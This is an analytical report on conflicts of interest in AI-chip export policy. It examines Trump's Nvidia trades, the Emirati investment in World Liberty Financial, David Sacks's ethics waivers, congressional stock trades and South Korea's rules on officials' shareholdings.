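The trading record supports much of this. The form lists about as many companies and funds as there are companies in the Schwab 1000. David Salem, a portfolio manager who reviewed the trades for CBS News, thought the accounts were copying an index by buying its shares individually and selling some at a loss to reduce tax. He noted that the busiest day for purchases, 23 March, was also the day major index providers updated their lists. Salem saw no evidence of insider trading, though he said he couldn't prove there was none. Eric Diton, another adviser, told CBS News that he had never seen a strategy that would justify so many trades. But he also thought there was too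 little inside information around to explain thousands of trades.

The purchases on 10 February fit the index explanation less well. The accounts bought between $1 million and $5 million each of Nvidia and Axon, though Axon was worth less than a fiftieth as much as Nvidia. A fund building a copy of the Schwab 1000 would have bought at least 50 times as much Nvidia as Axon. The mismatch suggests that a simple index copy cannot explain every trade, but it doesn't show that the President chose the shares, because a manager could have been following a different model or adjusting existing holdings.

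The senators also describe some purchases as "unsolicited", a broker's term for a trade the client requested without the broker recommending it. They use the term for purchases of stock in companies such as Micron and Dell, but not for the Nvidia purchases in January and February. IBTimes UK reports that the forms don't indicate which trades were unsolicited. Even if the senators are right, the client who placed the order could have been the outside manager.

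President Trump's son Eric said the family's assets were in "a blind trust", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Democrats accuse Trump of stock trade corruption* (2026). The White House, however, said in May that the President's children managed the trust that holds his assets. The owner of a blind trust doesn't know what it holds, but President Trump signed a 113-page list of his accounts' trades.

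The White House's reply therefore answers the charge of insider trading better than the charge of a conflict of interest. If managers choose every share, the President cannot be trading on secret information. But he can still know that he owns Nvidia shares, and a favourable decision still makes him richer. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, made this objection in comments to CNBC.

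The President has two other defences. The main conflict-of-interest statute exempts him, so he broke no recusal rule by making chip decisions. His policies also have public justifications that do not depend on his finances, such as Huang's argument, reported by Fortune (2025), that restrictions would let Chinese rivals dominate.

### Could the timing be chance?

Accounts that trade thousands of times will often buy shares just before good news. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a favourable decision will follow any given purchase within a week. If the purchases are independent, the chance of at least one match in *k* purchases is:

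**1 − (1 − q)^k**

With q = 5% and k = 20, the chance is 64%, even if the buyer knows nothing.

The accounts bought Nvidia nine times in the first quarter of 2026, and critics have matched two of those purchases with government announcements about its chips. Chance alone would produce roughly that many matches. If there were only two such announcements in the quarter's 90 days, a purchase on a random day had about an 18% chance of falling on the day of an announcement or in the seven days before it. Nine independent purchases would have an 83% chance of at least one match and a 49% chance of at least two.

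The purchases were probably not independent, because the accounts often bought many shares on the same day. If all nine Nvidia purchases had happened on one day, the chance of any match would have been only 18%. Across the whole portfolio, trading in batches means that one day's coincidental timing can produce many matches. At least seven of the 30 examples in the senators' letter involve trades made on 10 February.

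The probability *q* also depends on what counts as good news. The senators include government contracts, drug approvals and praise in speeches, and they chose their examples after seeing the trades. If only 1% of the quarter's 2,346 purchases came just before good news by chance, there would still be about 23 matches. The letter also cites CNN, which found 44 purchases in 2025 made in the week before the President praised the company online. To show that this was unusual, CNN would need to compare it with how often he praised companies whose shares the accounts had not just bought.

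This calculation weakens the case for insider trading but can't rule it out, because one informed purchase could easily go unnoticed among 2,346. It also doesn't show whether the President favoured Nvidia because he already owned its shares.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. The President publicly urged Nvidia to bring him back and said he had spoken "directly and indirectly" to board members. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the President told CNBC, "I made the deal."

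*Trump's Nvidia Holdings May Have Gained $15 Million* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose 31.48% that day, adding about $952 billion to the company's value. The accounts owned up to 370,000 Nvidia shares as of September. *'Psychotically crooked'* (Raw Story, 2026) puts the President's gain at up to $15 million.

The President was using the influence of his office on a company whose shares he owned, although reinstating a chief executive is not an export decision. The company also depends on his administration for licences. The Straits Times' *Trump’s Nvidia stake ballooned to as much as US$62m* (2026) reports that the administration was planning to name Nvidia and more than two dozen other AI companies as "national champions". A board in that position may find it hard to treat a President's request as ordinary advice.

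CNBC found no evidence that Trump's finances motivated him. Trump said "probably so" when asked whether the previous week's fall in technology shares had influenced him, but added that the long term mattered more, according to *Trump’s Nvidia stocks lost up to $104M before he helped Huang return* (Stanciuc, 2026). This answer shows that he was paying attention to share prices, but not that he was thinking of his own shares. The S&P 500 rose 4.73% on the day Huang returned, which any President would have welcomed.

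### Why estimates of his stake differ

The Washington Post estimated that the President held $13 million to $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August, compared with $615,000 to $1.3 million at the end of 2024. The range is wide because the uncertainty in the reported values grows with every trade. ABC News reported "at least $12 million" for an earlier date. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) reports "tens of millions of dollars", which fits most of the Post's range.

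The highest estimates are consistent with one another. A gain of just under $15 million from a 31.48% rise implies a stake worth about $47 million before the rise and $62 million after it. If the stake was worth only $13 million, the gain was about $3 million to $4 million. Headlines that omit "up to" before the $15 million figure present the top of this range as fact.

CNBC's much larger figures cover Nvidia and 24 companies linked to it, including customers and suppliers. By its upper estimate, these investments lost $104 million between the first reports about Huang and his return, then regained $38.5 million in a day, nearly $15 million of it from Nvidia. The wider figure probably exaggerates the President's financial interest in Huang, because it includes companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, whose shares also move for many unrelated reasons.

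Political Wire's *Trump Faced $104 Million in Nvidia-Linked Stock Losses* (2026) notes that CNBC also had to assume the holdings had not changed since September. The President gained less from Huang's return if the managers sold Nvidia in October, and more if they bought after the price fell. Even on CNBC's upper estimate, the 25 investments had only partly recovered by 27 November, when they were worth $71 million less than on 28 October.

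### The family's ties to Nvidia

The President's sons have business interests that could gain from Nvidia's success. They are officers at firms that have invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026).

Tangermann (2026), in *Trump’s Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal*, names two of the businesses. Eric Trump is a co-investor in a subsidiary of Hut 8, a data-centre company whose shares rose with Nvidia's. Donald Trump Jr. represents 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Tangermann describes as "heavily invested in Nvidia". The Times makes the narrower claim that the sons' firms and Nvidia own stakes in the same companies. A firm that owns Nvidia shares gains whenever their price rises, while a co-investor gains only if the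 company it and Nvidia both backed does well.

Nvidia told the Times that it was helping to speed up the building of AI infrastructure worldwide, which did not address the family's role. Nvidia can supply a start-up with both the money and the chips it needs, so it could make the family richer in ways that would not appear on the President's list of share trades. None of this shows that the sons influenced chip policy or that Nvidia chose the investments to please their father.

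### The Emirati investment and the chip approvals

The most serious allegation concerns World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that the President's family founded with the family of his special envoy, Steve Witkoff. In February 2026, 15 Democratic members of Congress asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate whether an investment in the company had influenced chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. Their letter relies mostly on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times.

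The investor was a firm belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, who also controls the AI company G42. House Oversight Democrats (2026) allege that the firm agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities, including one that the President owns 70% of, and $31 million went to entities linked to Witkoff. Two G42 executives joined World Liberty's five-member board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach.

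The Journal reported that the two sides signed the deal four days before the President took office in January 2025. In May his administration agreed to let the Emirates buy 500,000 advanced AI chips, including 100,000 for G42. American intelligence officials had worried about G42's links to China. Around the same time, another of Sheikh Tahnoon's firms, MGX, used World Liberty Financial's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a crypto exchange.

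President Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his family handled the business. World Liberty Financial said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal, and that the deal gave the investor no influence over policy.

The $187 million in payments is more than 12 times the highest estimate of the President's paper gain from Nvidia on the day Huang returned. If all of it had gone to the entity in which he owns 70%, his share would have been about $131 million. The coincidence formula cannot be usefully applied here, because a single investor was on both sides and there is no long list of unrelated trades to compare.

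There are still good reasons to doubt that the investment bought the approval. The administration wanted to replace the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule with agreements that kept friendly countries on American technology, and the Emirates promised large investments in the United States. The Biden administration had already allowed some chips to go to a Microsoft-run data centre in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to buy the same number of chips. Humain has no known stake in World Liberty Financial, which suggests that a company did not need such a stake to get approval. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Trump Organization also licenses its name to property projects in Saudi Arabia.

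### Records that could separate chance from intent

The investment managers could settle much of the dispute about the share trades, most usefully with records of what they bought for other clients on the same days. If thousands of customers using the same model also bought Nvidia on 6 January, in proportion to account size, the President almost certainly had nothing to do with that purchase. If only his accounts bought it, investigators would need to find out who placed the order and why.

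Brokers' order records would identify the person or program that placed each trade and give its exact time, which would show whether the February purchase came before the Armenian announcement. The management contracts would show whether the President or his children can give instructions or replace a manager who disappoints them. Phone records and messages could reveal any informal contact. Investigators would also need to know when officials settled the details of each chip decision, because a purchase made before then could not have been based on those details.

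Investigators would need White House records to find out whether President Trump's ownership of Nvidia shares influenced policy. Account statements or briefings would show how much he knew about his stake when he made each decision. Advisers' memos would show whether he followed their recommendations or overruled them in Nvidia's favour.

The House Democrats asked whether the Emirati approvals began in the White House or the Commerce Department, and whether career staff objected. BIS licence files should help answer both questions. If officials had recommended similar sales to G42 before the investment, the money probably made little difference. If the White House increased G42's allocation over their objections, its messages with Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives and with World Liberty Financial would be the next records to examine.

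## The record on advisers, the Commerce Department and Congress

The White House let its first AI adviser, David Sacks, keep hundreds of technology investments while he worked on chip exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sold his business to trusts for his children. Members of Congress from both parties traded Nvidia shares in 2025, and at least one was arguing for controls that would have hurt the company. No public evidence shows that an investment changed any of these officials' decisions on chips.

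### What Sacks sold and what he kept

President Trump chose Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, as AI and crypto adviser in December 2024. According to press reports quoted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the White House scaled the post back because he did not want to give up Craft or become a full-time official. He became a special government employee instead. Fortune (2024) noted that this post would not require him to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, though the conflict rules still applied.

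Sacks influenced chip policy. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, credits him in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) with negotiating the Emirati chip deal of May 2025 and helping to open the Chinese market to Nvidia and AMD. In September 2025 he urged senators to take new chip-export restrictions out of the annual defence bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

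Sacks received two waivers, the first of which, in March 2025, covered crypto. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) names some of the largest of these investments. Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies, which are hard to sell.

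The second waiver, in June 2025, covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in the developers of leading AI models and in big cloud companies, including xAI and Meta. He later said he had also sold his stake in Groq, a chip start-up, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*.

The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks and Craft still had in late 2025, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* reports that 438 investments were in companies classed as software or hardware makers, although the companies marketed themselves as AI businesses or had AI in their names. A narrow definition of an AI company makes the conflict look much smaller.

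But these counts don't show how much money was at stake. Hundreds of $1,000 stakes would matter less than a single $50 million one, and Sacks owns only part of the money Craft invests. It also matters which policies would help the companies. Craft has invested in Replit, an AI coding company that needs computing power, so Replit might gain if chips stayed in the United States and became cheaper. Start-ups like Replit have more to gain from other policies that Sacks supported, such as faster permits for data centres and a legal challenge to state AI laws.

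The Revolving Door Project says that Sacks also held an investment in the company that makes Nvidia's chips, which would have given him a reason to favour exports. The group does not give the amount or say when he sold.

The date of a sale could matter legally. The AI waiver came a month after the Emirati deal, and a waiver can't cover work an official has already done. If Sacks owned more than the exempt amount in a company the deal directly affected, he had to stay out of the negotiations. He may have owned less than that or sold in time, but outsiders can't check because his disclosure form is confidential.

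### How the White House justified the waivers

David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed the March waiver. It covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for the whole crypto industry. Sacks still had to stay out of decisions about a single company in which he had a disqualifying interest, so the waiver was narrower than the "blanket" waiver The Lever described.

The White House accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. It reasoned that the crypto stakes he had kept were "not so substantial" as to compromise his work, because they made up less than 3.8% of his total investments.

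Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that the waiver gave percentages without dollar amounts, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, a July 2025 article. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) puts Sacks's wealth at an estimated $2 billion. If all of that were investments, 3.8% would be $76 million. By comparison, a BIS licensing officer has no exemption for a holding of even $1,000 in a private company.

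Clark later called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance (Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025)). Every waiver under section 208 permits work that would otherwise be a crime, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. Her stronger criticism is that the White House did not do a rigorous, objective analysis. A finding that an interest is insubstantial is hard to take seriously if nobody outside the government knows how large the interest is.

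Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". This is a fair point, because Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology, after Sacks had sold his stake.

He also said that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. That defence is weaker, because the White House wrote in the March waiver that the decision was its own, and the President had fired OGE's director the month before. Sacks needed a waiver because some of his investments conflicted with his work, so OGE can at most have concluded that the sales and waivers dealt with the conflicts adequately.

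### Does expertise require investments?

Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, argues that AI policy needs people who understand the technology. She accepts that Sacks and his friends would benefit from good AI policy, but considers this "probably a small price to pay" for competence. Sacks told her that Washington is full of think-tank experts who have little sense of how the industry works.

Expertise is a good reason to hire someone from the industry, but they don't have to keep their investments to retain it. Selling $200 million of crypto did not reduce Sacks's knowledge of it. The better argument for letting him keep some stakes is that shares in private companies may sell only at a heavy discount, and few founders would accept that loss for a part-time, unpaid job.

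The March waiver did not rest on Sacks's expertise, a ground that the law accepts only for members of advisory committees.

Some of Sacks's opponents objected more to his policies than to his finances. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that his "bigger problem" with Sacks was his judgment.

### The dispute over days served

Sacks could continue his paid work for Craft only if he stayed within the 130-day limit for special government employees. In a September 2025 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked for the government. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration.

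Craft had said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only days when he did government work.

These statements may be accurate, but they leave no margin under the 130-day annual limit, which averages exactly two and a half days a week. At three days a week, Sacks would have reached the limit in mid-November 2025. OGE counts any day on which an official does more than minimal work, so a few substantial calls from California could count as a day. An outsider would need his log of days to determine whether he stayed within the limit.

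### Sacks's present role

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. Mitchell (2026) notes in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he had not served his 130 days consecutively. Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser.

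The council makes recommendations and does not decide chip licences, but it gives the industry direct access to the President. The Revolving Door Project says that 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, and Mitchell reports that they include Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. As a member of an advisory committee, Sacks could now receive a waiver based on the government's need for his expertise.

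By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily policy work, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Influence had passed to a wider group that included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In October the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton is a full-time senior official, so unlike Sacks he has to file a public disclosure form.

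### Howard Lutnick's sale to his children's trusts

Lutnick, who used to run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, promised to sell all his business interests within 90 days of his confirmation as Commerce Secretary on 18 February 2025. He finished in October, more than four months late, according to *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, a report for Public Citizen (Everson and Pasternak, 2026). The buyers were trusts for his four adult children. One son is now Cantor's chairman and another is its executive vice chairman.

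The sale ended Lutnick's own stake in Cantor. Section 208 does not count the interests of adult children, so he may work on general policies that make the firm more valuable. Everson and Pasternak criticise him for not using an independent blind trust, but that would not have solved the problem, because he would have known that the trust owned Cantor until the trustee sold it. A sale to an unrelated buyer would have removed the family's interest as well as his own.

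Everson and Pasternak make three allegations that bear on the family's businesses:

- **Data centres.** Newmark, a property company that Lutnick used to lead, has arranged more than $25 billion of deals for AI data centres, and his son Kyle sits on its board. As Commerce Secretary, Lutnick has promoted data centres and reportedly pressed Emirati officials to invest in American ones.
- **Rare earths.** In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to invest $1.6 billion in USA Rare Earth. The company also raised $1.5 billion from private investors, with Cantor as the lead agent.
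- **Nvidia shares.** Cantor holds about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock.

The Commerce Department has said that Lutnick has complied with his ethics agreement, including its terms on sales and recusal.

The data-centre allegation shows a family interest but is weak evidence of motive, because the President wants more data centres and any Commerce Secretary would probably promote them. Newmark's competitors also gain from a building boom. The rare-earth deal deserves closer examination because the department chose one company and Cantor stood to earn fees from that company's fundraising. Investigators would need to know whether Lutnick took part in the decision and how the company chose Cantor.

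The $1.2 billion figure for Nvidia shares is weak evidence. It comes from a November 2024 news article and a website that tracks shareholdings, so it may be out of date. A financial firm's reported holdings can also include options and shares that it holds to serve clients. If the firm owned $1.2 billion of Nvidia outright, a 5% rise in the share price would earn it $60 million.

### The officials who run BIS

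Lutnick can set the direction of chip policy, but BIS officials handle the licences. Everson and Pasternak examine three of the bureau's leaders. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads it, was a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, where he represented more than 50 clients, including Cisco, Meta, Boeing and Japan's trade ministry. His deputy, Joe Bartlett, worked for Skydio, a drone manufacturer whose exports the bureau regulates. Jessica Curyto, who works on technology security, came from the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy.

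These are past jobs and clients, not financial interests. The report lists no shares in chip companies or recusals for any of the three, and it does not allege that they favoured a former client on a chip licence. The clients it names for Kessler do not include Nvidia or AMD, but the list is incomplete. Meta buys huge numbers of AI chips, so it could benefit from restrictions that keep them in the United States.

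Federal impartiality rules generally bar officials for one year from matters that involve a former client. Most of those restrictions would have ended in spring 2026 for Kessler, who took office in March 2025. Public Citizen wants a two-year recusal period.

Readers can start to learn what these three own from their public disclosure forms, which the news organisation ProPublica collects in a database. Finding out whether they recused themselves is much harder because recusals are often unwritten. The licensing officers below them, who handle most chip licences, file confidential forms, and BIS doesn't publish the names of those who worked on an application. The public therefore can't see these officers' investments, recusals or decisions.

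### Kelly Loeffler and Groq

Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, invested $3 million in Groq in October 2025. Nvidia made its $20 billion deal with the start-up weeks later, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Deal With an AI Startup*. Craig Holman of Public Citizen said the timing "raises valid suspicions", because a member of the administration might have heard about the deal. A spokesperson for Loeffler said her portfolio is managed independently, without her direction or input.

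The case has little to do with chip policy. Loeffler's agency doesn't decide export licences, and she invested in Groq, not Nvidia. The deal was also between two companies, so any advance knowledge of it would more likely have come from them than from the government. Still, Loeffler invested in the same chip start-up whose shares Sacks had sold to avoid a conflict. The same investment can be a serious problem for one official and a minor one for another, depending on their jobs.

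### Nvidia trades in Congress

More than two dozen members of Congress reported trading Nvidia shares in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Won Trump's Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit*. The table lists six of them and their explanations.

| Member | Nvidia trades in 2025 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo Fields, Democrat | Bought at least $4 million in dozens of trades | None quoted |
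| Lisa McClain, Republican | Husband bought and sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth | Did not respond |
| Nancy Pelosi, Democrat | Husband bought $250,000 to $500,000 | She owns no shares and has no involvement |
| Michael McCaul, Republican | Family sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth | The assets are his wife's, and an outside manager trades them |
| Ro Khanna, Democrat | Family bought ten times | The shares are in his wife's family trust, which he doesn't control |
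| Gil Cisneros, Democrat | Bought $15,000 to $50,000 | Outside advisers handle daily trading |

Most members who gave an explanation said someone else had made the trades. As with the President's accounts, this is a defense against a charge of insider trading, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

McClain chairs the House Republican Conference, one of the leadership posts covered in Wei and Zhou's study of trading returns. She broke the STOCK Act's disclosure rules twice in recent months. She has denied insider trading in a separate controversy over xAI shares.

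Khanna represents the district where Nvidia is headquartered and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. He told NOTUS that the United States should sell China weaker chips but not its most advanced ones, which is close to the President's policy. That position would help both his family's shares and a major employer in his district, so nobody can infer his motive from it. The shares bought in the May 2025 purchase that NOTUS describes were worth between $15,000 and $50,000 and later rose by more than 50%, a gain of at least $7,500 to $25,000.

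Khanna said that a diversified trust "eliminates any conflicts". Executive branch officials could not rely on that argument, because their exemption for diversified funds does not cover a family trust that buys Nvidia shares directly.

### When holdings and positions conflict

McCaul has long argued for strong export controls on AI chips, even though they would tend to lower the value of Nvidia shares, which his family owned until at least June 2025. If his family's investments had determined his position, he would have favoured more exports.

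The timing of the sale doesn't suggest inside knowledge either. McCaul's family sold in June, shortly before Nvidia announced it would get licences for the H20, and the share price kept rising until October. McCaul's attorney said a third-party manager handled the Nvidia shares without instructions from McCaul's wife.

This is evidence against the idea that investments always decide votes, but it is only one case, and McCaul might have wanted stricter controls if his family had owned no Nvidia shares. Nvidia also lobbies members whether or not they own its stock. It spent almost $5 million on lobbying in 2025, and Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who introduced a bill to restrict chip sales to China, told NOTUS that the company was asking members to vote against any limits.

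### The Pelosi household and the CHIPS Act

The best-known chip trade in Congress came in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi was Speaker. On 17 June her husband, Paul, used options to buy 20,000 Nvidia shares at $100 each, when they were trading at almost $160. Congress was preparing to vote on the CHIPS Act, and critics accused the couple of profiting from advance knowledge.

Paul Pelosi sold 25,000 Nvidia shares on 26 July, two days before the House passed the bill, and reported a loss of about $341,000. A spokesman for the Speaker said her husband did not discuss trades with her beforehand and had sold at a loss to end what the spokesman called misinformation about the purchase.

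The timing and the choice of company weaken the accusation. Paul Pelosi had bought the options the year before, and they expired on 17 June, so he had to use or sell them by then or lose their value. Nvidia was also an odd choice for someone betting on the act's factory subsidies, because other companies make its chips.

The Speaker still had a conflict of interest because she could influence when the House voted on a major chip bill while her household owned millions of dollars of shares in a chip company. Selling the 25,000 shares for about $4.1 million removed that conflict, but after a later ten-for-one split they would have been worth about $41 million in mid-November 2026.

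### Why cases can't show how common the problem is

Reporters investigate officials whose investments look suspicious. Officials who own nothing relevant, or who sell everything before they start work, rarely make the news. This selection can make a harmless pattern look alarming. For example, if 100 of 500 officials with a say in chip policy own chip shares, the 400 who don't will rarely appear in the coverage.

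| | Favour more exports | Favour fewer exports |
|---|---|---|
| Own chip shares | 60 | 40 |
| Own no chip shares | 240 | 160 |

In this invented example, 60% of officials favour more exports whether or not they own shares, so owning shares makes no difference to their views. A reporter could still write 60 accurate stories about officials who would profit from the policy they favour. A researcher needs data on all four groups to find out whether the shares matter. McCaul belongs in the top right group, which gets much less attention.

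Everson and Pasternak partly avoid this problem because they reviewed all 112 Commerce Department appointees whose forms they could download from ProPublica's database. They identified 30 with significant conflicts, or 27%. That proportion is more informative than any single story, but it depends on counting past employers and clients as conflicts. They also set out to find the most egregious examples, and they say almost nothing about the other 82 officials.

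Uneven disclosure can also hide serious conflicts. The public knows about many of Sacks's investments because the White House published his waivers. An adviser with a similar portfolio who filed a confidential form and never asked for a waiver might attract no attention. Officials who disclose more can therefore look worse than those who disclose less, and the number of scandals in an agency may depend as much on how much it discloses as on how ethically its officials behave.

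Lutnick's sale alone shows that the rule has a gap, because a Commerce Secretary can pass a business to his adult children and go on making policy that affects its value.

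## Rules in other countries that make or buy AI chips

South Korea and Canada require senior officials, including the head of government, to sell their shares or hand them to a trustee. Taiwan and Japan let ministers keep their shares, but the shares must be locked in a trust. Britain, the Netherlands and the European Commission mostly decide case by case. The Korean rule has made officials sell, and a few people have given up a public post to keep their companies. But as of 2025 the rule exempted foreign shares, so a Korean minister could keep any amount of Nvidia stock.

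### South Korea: sell unless a committee objects

South Korea makes much of the world's advanced computer memory, through Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, and its government pays for computing power for national AI projects. If an official and their family together own more than 30 million won (about $20,000) of shares, the official must sell the shares or put them in a blind trust, according to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Blind Stock Trusts*. The family includes the spouse, parents, grandparents, children and grandchildren. The rule doesn't apply if a review committee finds that the shares have nothing to do with the official's job.

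American officials usually judge for themselves whether a holding conflicts with a particular decision. Korean officials whose shares total more than 30 million won must give them up unless they request a review and win it. This duty can arise without a purchase, if a rising share price takes the total past the threshold or if the official takes a new job or moves to another parliamentary committee.

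The rule covers everyone who has to publish their assets, as well as mid-level officials in some financial posts. *Lessons from South Korea* (Ko, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that elected officials and the top grade of administrators must publish theirs. The rule therefore covers the President and legislators. In March 2026 the government's ethics committee published the assets of 1,903 officials, not counting national legislators and judges.

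Officials have two months to act. Until 2020 they had one month, and they could work on related matters while the committee reviewed their case. Son reports in *'Preventing the Second Yoon Je and Kim Jowon'* that these reviews usually took one to two months. A 2020 amendment made officials stand aside during the review and doubled the maximum fine for ignoring this duty to 20 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily. Refusing to sell or set up a trust is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison.

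Putting shares in a Korean blind trust generally delays their sale rather than avoiding it. The trustee is supposed to sell them within 60 days, though the ethics committee can allow more time. Start-up shares may need the extension because they may have no buyers, and until the trustee finds one, the official knows exactly what is in the trust.

Start-up shares are also easy to undervalue. If there has been no large recent sale to an outsider, the ministry uses the highest of three figures: the face value, 80% of net assets per share, and a weighted average of earnings and net assets. Suppose an AI company loses money and has net assets of 5,000 won a share, but investors pay 50,000 won because they expect it to grow. Under the formula, each share counts as 4,000 won, so an official could own 7,500 of them, worth 375 million won to investors, without exceeding the 30 million won limit.

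### Korean cases: Naver, Samsung and Upstage

Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of the internet company Naver, became minister for small businesses and start-ups in 2025. The Korea Times' *SME minister nominee to sell entire $1.69 million stake in Naver* (2025) reports that Han planned to sell nearly 9,000 Naver shares, along with Han's mother's shares in Samsung Electronics and Hyundai. Naver's cloud business was soon competing for government AI support, so the sale removed a real conflict. Han could keep Apple and Tesla shares and exchange-traded funds because the rule did not cover them.

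The exemption for foreign shares leaves a large gap in AI policy because many of the companies with the most at stake are American. A Korean official who helps decide which processors the government buys would have to sell Samsung shares but not Nvidia shares. Park Jiwon, a Democratic Party legislator, proposed closing the gap in April 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Overseas Stocks Held by High-Ranking Officials Should Undergo Job-Related Conflict Review*. Two months later, The Asia Business Daily reported that a daughter of Bae Kyung-hoon, the nominee for science minister, held 56 million won in a fund that uses AI to pick large American companies. LG AI Research, which Bae used to run, had developed it.

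The most disputed Korean case concerns Ha Jung-woo, who was the President's senior secretary for AI from June 2025 to April 2026. Ha had received shares in the AI start-up Upstage for advising it. In August 2025 the government chose Upstage as one of five companies to build national AI models with public funding and computing power. A state-backed fund later invested 560 billion won ($370 million) in the company. Han Dong-hoon, who beat Ha in a parliamentary by-election in June 2026, called this a serious conflict of interest (The Korea Times' *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*).

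Upstage replied that Ha had followed standard procedures. It said 5,556 shares went into a blind trust and another 4,444, which Ha had not yet fully earned, went back to the chief executive at their face value of 100 won each. A lawyer close to Han noted that the shares reportedly traded privately for tens of thousands of won each, and suggested that the chief executive might be holding them for Ha to reclaim later. No public evidence shows such an arrangement. Start-ups commonly take back unearned shares at a nominal price when an adviser leaves, and the shareholder agreement included these terms.

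The dates of the share transfer and sale matter more than the price, because Ha may still have had an interest in Upstage when officials were comparing the bids. Ha's two months to sell the shares or set up a trust ran out in August 2025, the month of the selection. Investigators would need to know when the trustee received and sold the shares, and whether Ha had any part in the selection. Despite the dispute, President Lee Jae Myung named Ha standing vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee in August 2026, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea.

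Outsiders can't easily check compliance. Kim Hyun-dong (2026), in the news site iNews24, found that four of six presidential aides appointed since June had declared shares above the limit. Together with their families, the four declared shares worth 3.8 billion won. One of them, the communications secretary Seong Ki-hong, declared 2,194 Samsung shares. The forms show what the aides owned on the day they were appointed, and they may have sold since. The President's office did not answer when Kim asked.

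### Sales, resignations and lawsuits in Korea

Korea offers the best evidence that a rule on shareholdings changes what officials do. Lee Young, a start-ups minister in the previous government, gave up shares in two companies Lee had founded. Those shares had made up most of the 2.1 billion won of securities Lee declared a year earlier (The Asia Business Daily, *Minister Lee Young Reports 2.7 Billion Won in Assets*). In 2020 Jo Yoon-je, a member of the central bank's rate-setting board, had to miss interest rate decisions because of his shares. The committee reviewing them then found the shares relevant to his job and told him to sell those above the permitted limit within a month (Kim Eunbyeol, *Jo Yoon-je, KOREA's BOK Monetary Policy Committee Member, Must Dispose of Stocks*).

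Some people have turned down or left public office rather than sell shares in companies they founded. In 2013 Hwang Chul-joo, the founder of the chip equipment maker Jusung Engineering, withdrew as nominee to run the government's small-business agency after learning that a blind trust would mean selling his stake. Moon Heon-il, the mayor of a district in Seoul, owned about 17 billion won of shares in a software company he had founded. He sued when the committee ordered him to give them up, lost twice and resigned in October 2024 (The Asia Business Daily's *Lawsuit Defeat Related to Blank Trust of Shares in Moon Engineering*).

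In these cases, the rule kept two business owners from making decisions that might have enriched them, but it also deprived the government of a founder who knew how chips are made. Nobody can count the people who turned down a job before their names became public.

Families can also work around the rule. Another Seoul district mayor fought the committee in court over newspaper shares, arguing that they had nothing to do with his job, and lost in two courts. During the case, his wife gave 12,000 of the shares to their eldest daughter, according to the business news site Bizhankook. The daughter later married and dropped off the disclosure list.

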